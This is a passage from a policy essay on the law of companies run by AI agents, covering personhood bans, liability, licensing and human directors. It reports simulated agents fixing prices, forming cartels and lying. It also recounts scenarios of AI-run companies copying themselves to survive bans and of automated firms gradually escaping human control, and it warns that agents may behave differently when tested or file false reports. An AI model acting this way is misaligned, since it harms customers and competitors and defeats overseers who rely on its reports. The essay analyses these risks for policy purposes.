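Tennessee joined them in 2026. Forrest and Caravello explain in *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, that the state changed the general definition of "person" in its statutes to exclude AI, algorithms, software and machines of any type. Where another Tennessee statute lets a "person" manage a company, an AI presumably can't be the manager itself. In 2023, North Dakota considered a ban that would have denied personhood to corporations as well as AI, but its legislature replaced the ban with an ordinary definition of "person".

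None of these bans on AI personhood stops an AI from directing a company, because the company is the legal person. Suppose an Idaho robotaxi LLC leaves every decision to software. The LLC owns the car and owes the garage for repairs, and Idaho has granted the software no legal rights. If the garage sues, the judge has to recognise only the LLC as a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* also says that the bans do not address whether a non-person can run a corporation.

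Idaho's legislators took care that their ban on AI personhood would not affect companies. The sponsor's first draft denied personhood to all "inanimate objects", which arguably include corporations. Within a week she replaced it with a version that protects any company or other entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. The date presumably refers to kinds of entity, because otherwise the protection would leave out every company formed after it. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who sees a conflict between the ban and the legal personality of companies that operate through AI, and wants Idaho to repeal the ban.

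The bans might still matter for an LLC with no members. A Utah judge might conclude that such a company is only the AI under another name, and that the law forbids the court to recognise it. That would be much harder to argue about a company with a human owner. Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that recognise DAOs, which suggests that their legislators object more to treating software as a person than to having software inside a company.

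Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar an AI from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. It would also make the AI's owner or user responsible for any harm the AI causes. In June 2026, Forrest and Caravello described the bill as "seemingly dead" after a long delay in committee.

Even a rule like Ohio's would restrict only who can formally hold office. The shop owner who approves all her agents' proposals without reading them would comply with it. Whether the law should require more of human directors is a policy question that the present bans on AI personhood don't settle.

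## What harm could such a company do that existing law would miss?

A company run by software must obey the same laws as any other company. It can owe damages for a crash or lose its licence. But much of the law works by giving particular people a reason to keep the company out of trouble, and a fully self-driving corporation doesn't have those people.

The absence of people in such a company matters in different ways for accidents, for deliberate lawbreaking that raises profits, and for a gradual loss of human control over the economy. A remedy for one of these harms may do nothing about the others.

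| Harm | Example | What existing law lacks | What a remedy would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents | A robotaxi injures a pedestrian | A manager with a personal reason to be careful | Prevent errors and make sure somebody can pay |
| Lawbreaking for profit | A company's agent joins a price cartel | A decision-maker who fears punishment | Make the offence unprofitable, or reach the people who gain from it |
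| Loss of human control | Automated companies trade mainly with each other and neglect human needs | An unlawful act to punish | Change ownership, taxes or competition across whole markets |

### Algorithmic failure

Armour and Eidenmüller use the term "algorithmic failure" for an unlawful act by an algorithm, accidental or deliberate, that causes physical or financial harm. A robotaxi company's software might misjudge a wet road, or it might skip a brake repair because the fine would cost less than the repair. The term does not cover lawful harm.

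They expected such failures to be severe because an algorithm pursues its goal rigidly, without the discretion a human board would use. They ask whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise its short-term share price. The trials with language models exposed another problem when the agent running Andon Market forgot its own staff rules and did not reliably follow labour law. A better-chosen goal might prevent the power plant from being run recklessly, but it would not stop an agent from forgetting its rules.

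Company law mainly protects investors from managers and leaves most harm to outsiders to general rules, such as those on pollution. Armour and Eidenmüller expect this emphasis to shift. Investors need less protection from software if it has no interests of its own. But outsiders need more protection, because personal liability for managers is one of the main ways the law discourages companies from taking risks at other people's expense, and that threat doesn't work on software. A requirement to have human directors would then mainly protect the public.

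Investors may still need more protection than this suggests, since language models don't follow their goals exactly. But investors can refuse to buy shares in a company they distrust, while pedestrians can't choose which robotaxis they encounter. Some owners would also benefit. Armour and Eidenmüller warn that automated subsidiaries would appeal to businesses that want to avoid liability.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar incentive. A company that deploys AI without verifying its work keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the risk of a rare catastrophe. Skipping verification can therefore be rational for the company even when it is bad for society.

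### What restrains a human manager

Five pressures commonly restrain the people who run companies. Few of them have a close counterpart for an AI.

| Pressure on a human manager | Counterpart for an AI |
| --- | --- |
| Personal liability | None of its own, because it has no savings. Damages reduce the company's assets |
| Prison | None |
| Dismissal | An owner can replace the model, if the company has an owner |
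| Reputation | The company and the model's developer can lose theirs, but the AI has no career to protect |
| Conscience | Training leads some models to refuse some acts |

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) concludes that nobody can deter an AI-run company from pursuing its goal. A court can't jail the software, friends and relatives can't shame it, and it would value its own survival only as a means to its goal. However, he distinguishes this from deterring it from a particular way of reaching that goal. If the goal is profit, the law mostly needs to deter harmful ways of pursuing it, such as the robotaxi company leaving brakes unrepaired to save money.

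Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the law can influence an AI's choice of methods. Any agent needs money and computing power to pursue a long-term goal, so a penalty that takes these away makes the goal harder to reach. A competent agent would obey the law to protect its resources, even if it didn't care about the law itself.

Deterrence requires large penalties. Suppose a cartel would earn a company $50,000 and regulators catch one cartel in ten. A fine of $200,000 costs the company $20,000 on average, so an agent that only compares expected profits will join the cartel. The fine would have to exceed $500,000 to change its decision, and a company with $30,000 cannot pay that. A human manager might refuse because a one-in-ten chance of prison is frightening.

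The agent must also remember the penalty and connect it with what it is about to do. An agent that loses track of last month's orders may also forget a fine. In the simulated vending games, some models refused deals because they expected consequences, but those games had no real fines.

Human managers set a low standard for comparison. Armour has argued elsewhere that a duty only to act in good faith does little to make directors take legal compliance seriously. Managers may also hide a problem to protect their bonus or job, a motive that an AI without a salary or career lacks. Replacing managers with AI therefore removes some reasons to break the law as well as some reasons to obey it. Armour and Eidenmüller also argue that algorithms act in neither good nor bad faith, which would make the good-faith test hard to apply to software.

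### Proving a crime that no human intended

Many serious crimes require proof that somebody intended the act or knew about it. LoPucki imagines a founder who tells the software to maximise financial returns and lets it choose how. If the software later directs a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended it. They might have to settle for a lesser charge of reckless initiation, which means launching the software without proper regard for the danger. Legal scholars use the term "accountability gap" for cases in which nobody is held responsible for what such software does.

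Arbel and colleagues give a household example. An AI assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection, and its user taps "Yes" without considering how it will do so. A swarm of agents then routes the user's traffic through nearby networks, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. Three months later the FBI arrives to investigate unauthorised access to government systems, which is a felony.

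In a company, much would depend on what the owner knew. If the owner told the agent to form a cartel, those instructions are evidence of intent. An owner who finds the cartel in the agent's emails and lets it continue at least knows about it. The case is harder when the owner sets a lawful goal and never checks how the agent pursues it. Such an owner can profit from a crime without knowing about it, and has a reason not to find out.

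A charge based on recklessness could weaken that incentive, and published tests may make recklessness easier to prove. In simulations, several models fixed prices when told that only their final bank balance counted. If an owner has read those results, gives one of those models the same instruction and never checks on it, the owner will find it harder to claim that the price-fixing was a surprise.

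The agent's written reasoning might also help prosecutors. During a simulated game, one model wrote that price-fixing could violate US competition law, which is clearer evidence than most human cartels leave behind. A court may or may not treat that note as the company's own knowledge. This matters less to victims, who can usually claim damages without proving criminal intent. The gap in existing law is therefore mainly in punishment, as long as the company can pay its victims.

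### Would AI-run companies do best in crime?

LoPucki argues that algorithmic entities would have their greatest advantage over human-run businesses in crime. He starts from the point that a program without a company could already encrypt people's files, demand a ransom and receive it in bitcoin. But it could not lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier, because it has no legal identity.

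It would be risky for software to pose as a human, because creating a false identity is a crime and a business partner may eventually want to meet the person. A company gives the software a lawful identity, and different employees can represent it without seeming odd. LoPucki imagines a company whose software matches assassins with customers and launders its fees through layers of other companies.

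Software in such a company would also have advantages over a human criminal. It has no body to imprison and no sympathy for victims unless its designers have given it some. It can copy itself and register a new company for each copy, and LoPucki says registration takes as little as an hour and $70 in some places. In his example, ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of banning AI-run companies. If the software has a copy in each, an average of one will survive. If the ten decisions are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one copy survives.

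Human criminals already have much of this through shell companies, which exist mainly to hold assets or hide an owner. LoPucki describes shell companies as an essential tool for money laundering, though they are common in legitimate business too. According to figures he cites from 2015, they had bought three-quarters of the homes sold for more than $5 million in Los Angeles over the previous three years. Bayern had already argued that controlling a company lets an algorithm do little that it couldn't do with one willing human's help. LoPucki answers that the human might have scruples, and that police could arrest that person.

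Police can often arrest the founder of an AI-run company too. LoPucki's list of motives for founding one includes terrorism, private gain and curiosity. Terrorists and profit-seekers want a particular result, and their instructions to the company or the payments may prove it. A founder who is only curious is harder to trace, because they may receive nothing from the company after its launch. LoPucki also suggests that people might leave their wealth to such a company, with instructions to manipulate their descendants or promote their prejudices. These founders couldn't be prosecuted because they would already be dead.

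His claim about ruthlessness only partly fits current models. Claude Fable 5 proposed cartels in a simulation but refused to commit insurance fraud. A company that uses a commercial model could also lose access to it. A criminal could avoid both obstacles by modifying a model that anyone can download.

Copying also has drawbacks. A new copy has no customers or bank account, and no money unless the original shares its own. Identical copies share weaknesses, so a trick that exposes one may expose them all. Even a single company would struggle in a business full of fraudsters. Models in the vending simulations lost money to fraudulent wholesalers, and a criminal business couldn't sue to get its money back.

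LoPucki is right that an AI-run company could continue a crime after its founder died or lost control of it. The evidence gives much less support to his claim that such companies would prosper first in crime. Price-fixing and withholding refunds seem a more immediate concern than assassination, because agents have already tried both in simulations and an owner could profit from them without asking for either.

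### Companies that obey the law and stop serving people

A company can also do harm without committing a crime or causing an accident. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions and ends with human extinction.

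Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that use it negotiate faster and produce more, so their competitors have to adopt it too. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another. Eventually they need no supplies from outside the group. They still sell people large quantities of cheap goods, and their human boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or only keep it content. Later, when the companies no longer need to please people, they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

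Nobody can identify an unlawful act in most of this story, so most of it contains no algorithmic failure. Critch notes that US competition law relies on a consumer welfare standard, which makes it hard to bring a case against companies that sell so much at such low prices. Stopping one company wouldn't help, since another would take its place. In a second version of the story, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich. All three versions have the same result because competition, rather than any particular company, drives the process.

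In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a broader version, "gradual disempowerment", which no AI has to plan. In Jedlička's summary (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), people first lose their economic role as AI replaces their labour and makes business decisions for them. They also lose influence over culture, which AI increasingly produces, and over the state, which can function without their participation.

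*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows how economists might model part of the process. In this model, AI agents can form their own organisations, whereas older machines had to work inside human firms. Their success depends on coordination as well as skill at individual tasks. Poor coordination still limits today's agents, such as those at the start-up HurumoAI.

#### The economic objection

People would still own the companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the human owners of capital. If AIs earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax anything left over. People would also keep their influence as customers, because companies make what buyers with money want. A comment in the online discussion *Gradual disempowerment* adds that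 today's companies already serve shareholders fairly well, even when the shareholders know little about what the companies are doing.

This objection holds only if the company has owners who can replace the software. The LLC with no members has no such owner, and neither do two LLCs that own each other. These structures would therefore matter much more in a production web than in a road accident. A human owner could also give up control voluntarily. If weekly meetings with the board make a company slower than its rivals, the board may tell the software to stop consulting it, and every other board then has a reason to do the same.

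A reader's comment on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humans with the eighteenth-century aristocracy. Aristocrats might have kept their power longer by resisting the industrial revolution together, but as individuals they had no coherent shared interest in doing so. Shareholders could face the same problem, since each can profit from faster automation even if it weakens them as a group.

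Ownership also protects only people who own something. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated, and considers this more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. For a person with no shares and no job, the two outcomes might be much the same.

#### The political objection

Governments could intervene before people lost control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses doubt that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would compete so hard that they gave up their own power, especially if reliable AI advisers were warning them. People would also have time to understand a gradual danger. The essay's rough guess is that a world in which AI is technically safe but all humans lose power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

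Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the decline. People organise, strike and vote, and how they interpret a new technology affects what happens next. He isn't entirely reassured by this, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

In Critch's third story, some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but by then so many others depend on it that a shutdown would mean civil war. Political resistance is therefore more likely to work early, when companies are easier to restrain but the danger is harder to demonstrate.

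Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level as well as making individual AI systems safer, but says nobody has yet worked out what level is tolerable in a given industry. There is also no simple warning sign that a production web is forming. Andon Labs' shop and café sell to people, so they are nothing like one. A rise in trade between AI-run companies would be worth watching, but steelmakers also sell mostly to other businesses, and they differ from a production web because their steel eventually becomes cars and buildings that people want.

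## Should a company run by AI need approval before it operates?

Companies once needed the state's permission to exist. When Elizabeth I chartered a mining company, the Mines Royal, in 1568, the charter, quoted by Watson, justified the grant by its likely benefit to the realm. Most countries have since replaced such grants with registration, so anyone who files the right papers can form a company without an official judging whether the business is a good idea. But a fully self-driving corporation has no human managers to punish if it breaks the law, which strengthens the case for checking it before it operates.

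### Register, license or test

A state could add conditions but keep *registration as of right*, meaning that the registrar must accept any company that meets them. Argentina's bill took this approach at first, requiring an automated company only to declare its automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call this "A label, not a leash" in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). By August the government had said such companies would also need a responsible human, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026).

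Under a *discretionary licence*, officials decide case by case which companies to admit. Delaware is considering something similar. A draft bill would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a legal entity managed by an AI agent, and allow it only inside a regulatory sandbox, a limited trial that officials supervise. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says a committee would decide which applicants to admit, with members including Delaware's secretary of state, attorney general, supreme court chief justice and outside technologists. Officials could suspend an AIC, revoke its authorisation or ask a court to dissolve it. This account comes from people promoting the proposal, as Patibanda-Sanchez is the secretary of state and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project.

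Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that individual tests would generally last no more than 24 months and that the legislature returns in January 2027. The draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

*Technical testing* examines the AI instead of the application. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "autonomy certificates", which state how independently an agent may operate. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a private company, a working copy of its agent and evidence of how much the agent relies on its user. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate.

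### A permitted range of goals

Armour and Eidenmüller want to keep registration as of right, but would require the company to pursue only goals within a permitted range, which they call a corridor, for as long as it exists. The founders would declare at registration that the company's goals fall within the range. If the company left the range, the state would wind it up and strike it off the register. They would also consider requiring proof of insurance for registration.

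In an ordinary company, a clause about its purpose leaves the directors plenty of room to interpret it. Armour and Eidenmüller point out that when an algorithm controls everything, a rule about the company's goals is in effect a rule about the algorithm's goals. A robotaxi company's software might, for example, maximise this score:

score = yearly profit − *w* × expected number of injuries

Suppose a brake repair costs £400 and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of injuring someone. If *w* is the value in pounds that the software places on avoiding an injury, it orders the repair only if 0.001 × *w* is more than £400, so *w* has to exceed £400,000. A law could set a minimum of £2 million for *w*, and an inspector could look the number up in the code. The essay doesn't say which goals the range should contain. Its introduction suggests that someone might assess the controlling algorithm in advance,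 but the detailed proposal relies on the founders' declaration.

Armour and Eidenmüller think it would be wrong to let the registrar admit only "socially acceptable" companies and then monitor their business. Founders could not predict whether their company would be approved, so they would spend more on applications, and investors would avoid some risky but profitable businesses. Armour and Eidenmüller also see a possible human rights problem, because officials could arbitrarily restrict people's freedom to do business.

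Delaware's plan shows that the worry about uncertainty is reasonable. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, said in WHYY's *Not putting brakes on* that officials had given little detail about who would be allowed in. He hopes they will be reluctant to admit hazardous businesses, but nothing published so far guarantees it. Arbitrariness is easier to limit. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which defends government approval of AI models, argues that such a system's procedures protect developers who feel wronged. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would answer much of the objection, but they would also slow decisions.

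### The same declaration for an honest agent and a cheat

Current AI agents have no *w* to look up. The owner gives a language model instructions in ordinary words, such as "make a profit and obey the law", and how the model carries them out depends heavily on its training. In Andon Labs' vending simulations, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 had the same goal, but only Fable 5 lied. If each model ran a company, the two founders could file the same declaration in good faith, even though their companies might behave differently.

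Armour and Eidenmüller accept that an algorithm with a permitted goal may still act unlawfully, and rely on liability to deal with that. But they assumed that the goal would determine most of what the algorithm did. A language model's goal determines much less of what it does, so a declaration of the goal would mainly catch founders who admit to an unacceptable purpose.

The duty to stay within the range is also hard to enforce. An owner can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute, and the register would still show the old ones. A court might also hesitate to wind up a company for a small breach, since employees may lose their jobs and suppliers may have to wait for their money. That is a reason to let officials suspend a company first, as Delaware proposes.

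### What an examiner could inspect

An examiner could read an agent's instructions, list its tools and check its spending limits. These checks would be useful because a payment card capped at $500 restricts an agent more reliably than a rule in a charter. The model itself is much harder to examine because it consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read its goals from them. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents whose decisions cannot be interpreted and which act at great speed and scale.

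The examiner would also depend on the developer for information. According to *Governance & Regulation*, an online survey of the field, the 2025 AI Agent Index studied 30 leading agents and found that most developers disclose little about safety and evaluations. And it may be unclear what the examiner is approving, because a "single" agent is often many instances of several models, as Arbel and colleagues note.

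That leaves tests of behaviour, which need many decisions to show that serious failures are rare. If an agent makes 300 decisions without a serious failure, the examiner can be about 95% confident only that its failure rate is below 1%. At 50 decisions a day, a 1% rate would mean a failure every other day on average. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 decisions without a failure. If a simulated year of vending contained 1,000 real decisions, the test would need 30 simulated years and about $24,000 in fees for GPT-6 Astra. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the test, and an agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently in a real shop.

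Autonomy certificates avoid some of these difficulties by measuring only how much help an agent needs from a user. The examiner first lets the agent work alone. If it falls short of a set success rate, the examiner lets a user approve its actions, then give it advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. On this scale, a fully self-driving corporation needs an agent at the highest level, where the user can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The certificate would help to show whether an agent can run a business alone, but not whether it would pay refunds.

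### When the model changes

Approval loses much of its value if the company can replace the AI the next day. An autonomy certificate therefore covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting. If any of these changes in a way that affects the AI's behaviour, the developer has to renew the certificate. Minor updates have a faster renewal procedure.

Deciding which changes are minor won't be easy. Claude Opus 4.8 sounds like a small step from Opus 4.7, but it lost far more money to fraudsters in the vending simulations. An agent can also change while its model stays the same, because it keeps adding to its own notes. At the start-up HurumoAI, such notes came to include false claims.

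The company may not control when it changes models either, because if its supplier retires the approved model, it has to switch or close. One solution is to agree on some changes in advance. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes this for government AI. An application to Congress would list "permitted modifications" along with the system's guardrails and users. A shop's approval could similarly allow new products and prices but require new tests for a different model or a higher spending limit.

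### Bank directors and driverless cars

Licensing already works for some people and machines whose mistakes can cause serious harm. In the United Kingdom, a bank's executive directors and chair need the regulators' approval before they start work. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars.

| | UK bank directors | California driverless cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
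| What the regulator examines | Honesty and reputation, competence, personal finances | The manufacturer's tests, safety plans and ability to pay damages |
| What the approval covers | One person in a particular role at one bank | Stated roads, speeds and conditions |
| What can end it | Evidence that the person is no longer fit, such as dishonesty or serious mismanagement | Unsafe cars, or false information about safety |
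| What could carry over to an AI-run company | A record of past conduct, approval for one role | Limits on what the AI may do, reports of accidents |
| What would not | The threat to a career | Failures that outsiders can usually see |

Regulators can vet a prospective bank director by asking former employers about them and looking for past convictions or bankruptcies. A new AI model has no such history, but an older one may have run hundreds of companies. A regulator that collected reports from all of them would know more about the model than about most people. A model has no personal finances, so the regulator would have to look at the company's finances instead.

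The car permit is the closer match because it also covers software and limits where that software may operate. The DMV relies largely on the manufacturer's evidence, so the permit system depends on manufacturers being honest. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

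One decision took Cruise's whole driverless fleet off California's roads, which makes sense when every car runs the same software. The same reasoning would apply to 500 companies run by the same agent. But their failures could be harder to notice than a crash in a city street, which has witnesses. A customer who never receives a refund may not know that hundreds of others were treated the same way. The regulator might also have to rely on the agent's own reports, which may be false.

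### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act regulates particular kinds of decision and doesn't list running a company as a high-risk use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names hiring, credit, healthcare and critical infrastructure as areas where agents that make consequential decisions count as high-risk. For example, the Stockholm café's agent, Mona, was doing high-risk work when it interviewed and hired baristas, but not when it ordered bread and eggs.

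High-risk AI systems must be assessed before use, keep logs, have human oversight and be entered in an EU database. Providers assess their own systems for hiring and most other listed uses, so this is mostly not a licence. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the database as recording that a system exists and who provides it, which limits its value as a check.

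None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for listed uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Commission has powers over the companies that provide general-purpose models, such as Google, whose Gemini model runs Mona. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, carry out its own evaluation of a model and fine the provider. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Providers of the most powerful models must test them against attacks and report serious incidents. These powers concern the model, so the Commission could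 examine Gemini without considering how the café treats its suppliers. If it ordered a model's withdrawal, every business that relied on that model would have to find another, including those that had done nothing wrong.

### Who would need a licence?

Several proposals for licensing or testing AI also focus on the model. A framework that two US senators published in 2023 would require a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*). The campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator to license frontier developers under a three-tier system. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Secure AI Development Act, part of a package from Senator Mark Warner, would require testing of advanced models before release.

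Other proposals would apply more directly to a company run by AI. Warner's June 2026 draft of another bill would make providers register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents could act for users on major online platforms, according to Enterprise DNA's *Senate AI AGENT Act Would Force Agent Providers to Register*. In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell would exempt agents that fill in forms but consider licences for those that spend money or sign contracts, a group that would include almost any agent able to run a company. In *Agents, Inc* (2026), Kevin Werbach instead proposes voluntary registration, with legal protections as an incentive to join and a financial bond at the highest tier.

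### Cost, delay and incumbents

The $24,000 in model fees for the test above would exceed the Stockholm café's entire starting budget of about $21,000, and the examiner's pay would be extra. A large owner could spread the expense across many companies. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design once and then separately approve the manufacture of copies. If 500 robotaxi companies likewise used one tested system in the same way, the model fees would come to less than $50 each. A founder with one unusual shop would have to pay the full amount.

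Slow approval is a particular problem for software that changes so quickly. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was the best model in the vending simulation. If a company had applied to use it then and waited three months for approval, GPT-6 Astra would already have overtaken it. Slow approval can also leave a company using a version with a known fault while the replacement waits to be tested. Hadfield (2026) suggests regulatory markets, in which private companies compete to provide regulatory services. Competition could shorten the wait, but an examiner paid by applicants has a reason to be lenient.

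Established companies may also shape the rules to keep others out. *Aucun humain aux commandes* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, warned Delaware's governor in a letter that "opaque forces" could capture the regulatory system for anticompetitive ends. Fasken says each AIC would need guardrails encoded before deployment, and WHYY describes Norm Ai's business as encoding law and regulation into AI systems. Norm Ai, which leads the project, may therefore have a conflict of interest, since it could profit from the requirements. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai.

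These costs are easier to justify where a mistake could injure people or cause losses the company could never repay. For a small company that sells digital products, registration and a spending limit would probably be enough. Much of the more dangerous work, such as running robotaxis, already needs a licence or permit, whether humans or AI manage the company. Delaware excludes banking from its trial. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would make registration of their proposed A-corps (companies owned by humans and run by AI) mandatory in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare.

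Any special approval rule for AI-run companies also needs a definition that is hard to avoid. Argentina's original bill, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, covers companies that need no employees or other human staff for their ordinary operations. Andon Market would fall outside it because the shop has clerks, even though an AI manages them. A definition based on who makes the decisions would include the shop, but a founder could avoid it by appointing a human director who signs whatever the software proposes.

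## Should the law keep a human in charge, or build limits into the AI?

Approving a company before it opens does little to control the decisions it makes afterwards. Lawmakers could control those decisions by requiring a human director, restricting what the software can do, or doing both. A director can use judgement in unforeseen situations, but may not be paying attention. Built-in limits such as a spending cap apply consistently to every order, though they prevent only the problems their author anticipated.

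### The case for a human director

Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues that corporations affect so many people that they should keep human directors and officers. After a scandal like the accounting fraud at Enron, the public wants to know which individuals were responsible, and would not accept an answer that led only to companies owned by other companies. Rhee also wants decisions made by people who have faced ethical dilemmas. He contrasts Ford, which in the 1970s did a cost-benefit analysis of a car that was killing its customers in fires, with Johnson & Johnson, which recalled all its Tylenol in 1982 after a criminal had poisoned some of it. Because humans made both decisions, the examples are weak evidence that human directors behave well, though they do show that somebody could be blamed or praised.

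With a human director, a court also has someone to question under oath and to punish, and a dismissed employee has someone to appeal to. In the 1991 *USACafes* case, a corporation managed a partnership. Investors alleged that it had sold the partnership's assets too cheaply because the buyer had made side payments to the corporation's directors. The Delaware court let the investors sue those directors personally. As Rhee points out, a court can follow a chain of companies like this until it reaches a person, but if an AI is the manager, the court reaches only software.

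Armour and Eidenmüller say the traditional case for human directors, which rests on transparency and accountability, is weak. They find it inconsistent with partnership law, which commonly lets a company serve as the general partner, the member that manages the business. If a company can fill that role, it is hard to see why a board needs a human. They also cite the law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, who would let companies hire a specialist firm as their board. They add that countries might still require human directors for other reasons, such as rules on the gender balance of boards.

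The comparison works only if the company acting as manager has people behind it. The corporation in *USACafes* did, and so would a firm that sold board services. If that company could be an LLC run by software, the law would lose the people it has always had behind the manager. Once companies can run themselves, a human-director rule would mainly protect the public, so it can be worth having even if it never did much for shareholders. Its practical weakness is that a person can be a director without doing the job.

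### The director who signs everything

Figurehead directors existed long before AI. The Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund was a Cayman Islands hedge fund that collapsed in 2009. Its two directors, the brother and stepfather of the man who ran it, signed what he sent them. In 2011 a Cayman judge ordered them to pay $111 million for wilful neglect. An appeal court reversed the order in 2015 because it found that their neglect was not wilful, and the fund's rules protected directors from liability for lesser neglect.

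A legislature could ban such excuses for directors of AI-run companies. That would deter some figureheads, but it wouldn't give the remaining directors enough time to review their companies' decisions. If one person directed 500 robotaxi companies that each made 40 decisions a day, reviewing all 20,000 in an eight-hour day would leave less than a second and a half for each. Limiting how many AI-run companies one person may direct would address the lack of time more directly than a larger penalty.

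Directors who do pay attention may still find it risky to overrule the company's AI. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, expects directors to measure their decisions against the AI's prediction and to rely on it for tough judgement calls. A director who wrongly overrules the AI has to explain why, while one who wrongly follows it can point to its advice. In a shorter version of the essay, *AI Judgment Rules* (2024), she concludes that the law has to reconsider what it means for a board to own its decision. The existing duties of boards that consult outside experts don't fit well, because nobody can question a black-box model as they would an accountant. She also warns that tight regulation would deprive boards of a powerful tool.

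Better-qualified directors would help a little. Armour and Eidenmüller report that only 3% of US public company boards had a technology committee in 2013, and they expect boards to need more members who understand the software. But expertise offers less protection against over-trusting a machine than one might hope.

### How well people supervise machines

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion instead of checking for oneself "automation bias". In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a computer aid for a monitoring task in a simulated cockpit. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report a problem, its users were more likely to miss the problem than people who had no aid. Some also followed its wrong advice even though other instruments they knew to be accurate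 contradicted it.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found the same thing among professionals in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% when the suggestion was correct to about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

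Supervision may also get worse as the software improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI help in assessing job applications. Recruiters given a better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those given a worse one. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better.

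None of these experiments involved company directors, who have longer to think and can ask for more information. Still, the results suggest that human supervision is most useful now, while AI agents make mistakes that an ordinary employee can spot, such as ordering eggs for a café without a stove. If an AI becomes a much better manager than the director supervising it, overruling it may make the company's decisions worse, and accountability would then be almost the only reason to keep the director.

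In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight required of them, and that the policies can make a bad system look acceptable. He proposes that agencies show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. A regulator could apply this to companies by planting bad orders among the real ones and counting how many the director catches. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

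### Two designs in between

*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* would let AI manage private partnerships and LLCs below a certain size. Rhee suggests excluding firms with assets above $10 billion, net assets above $1 billion or more than 5,000 employees, though he says regulators should decide the exact limits. He is writing about a future self-aware AI that the law would recognise as a person, but the same limits could apply to an agent without legal personhood.

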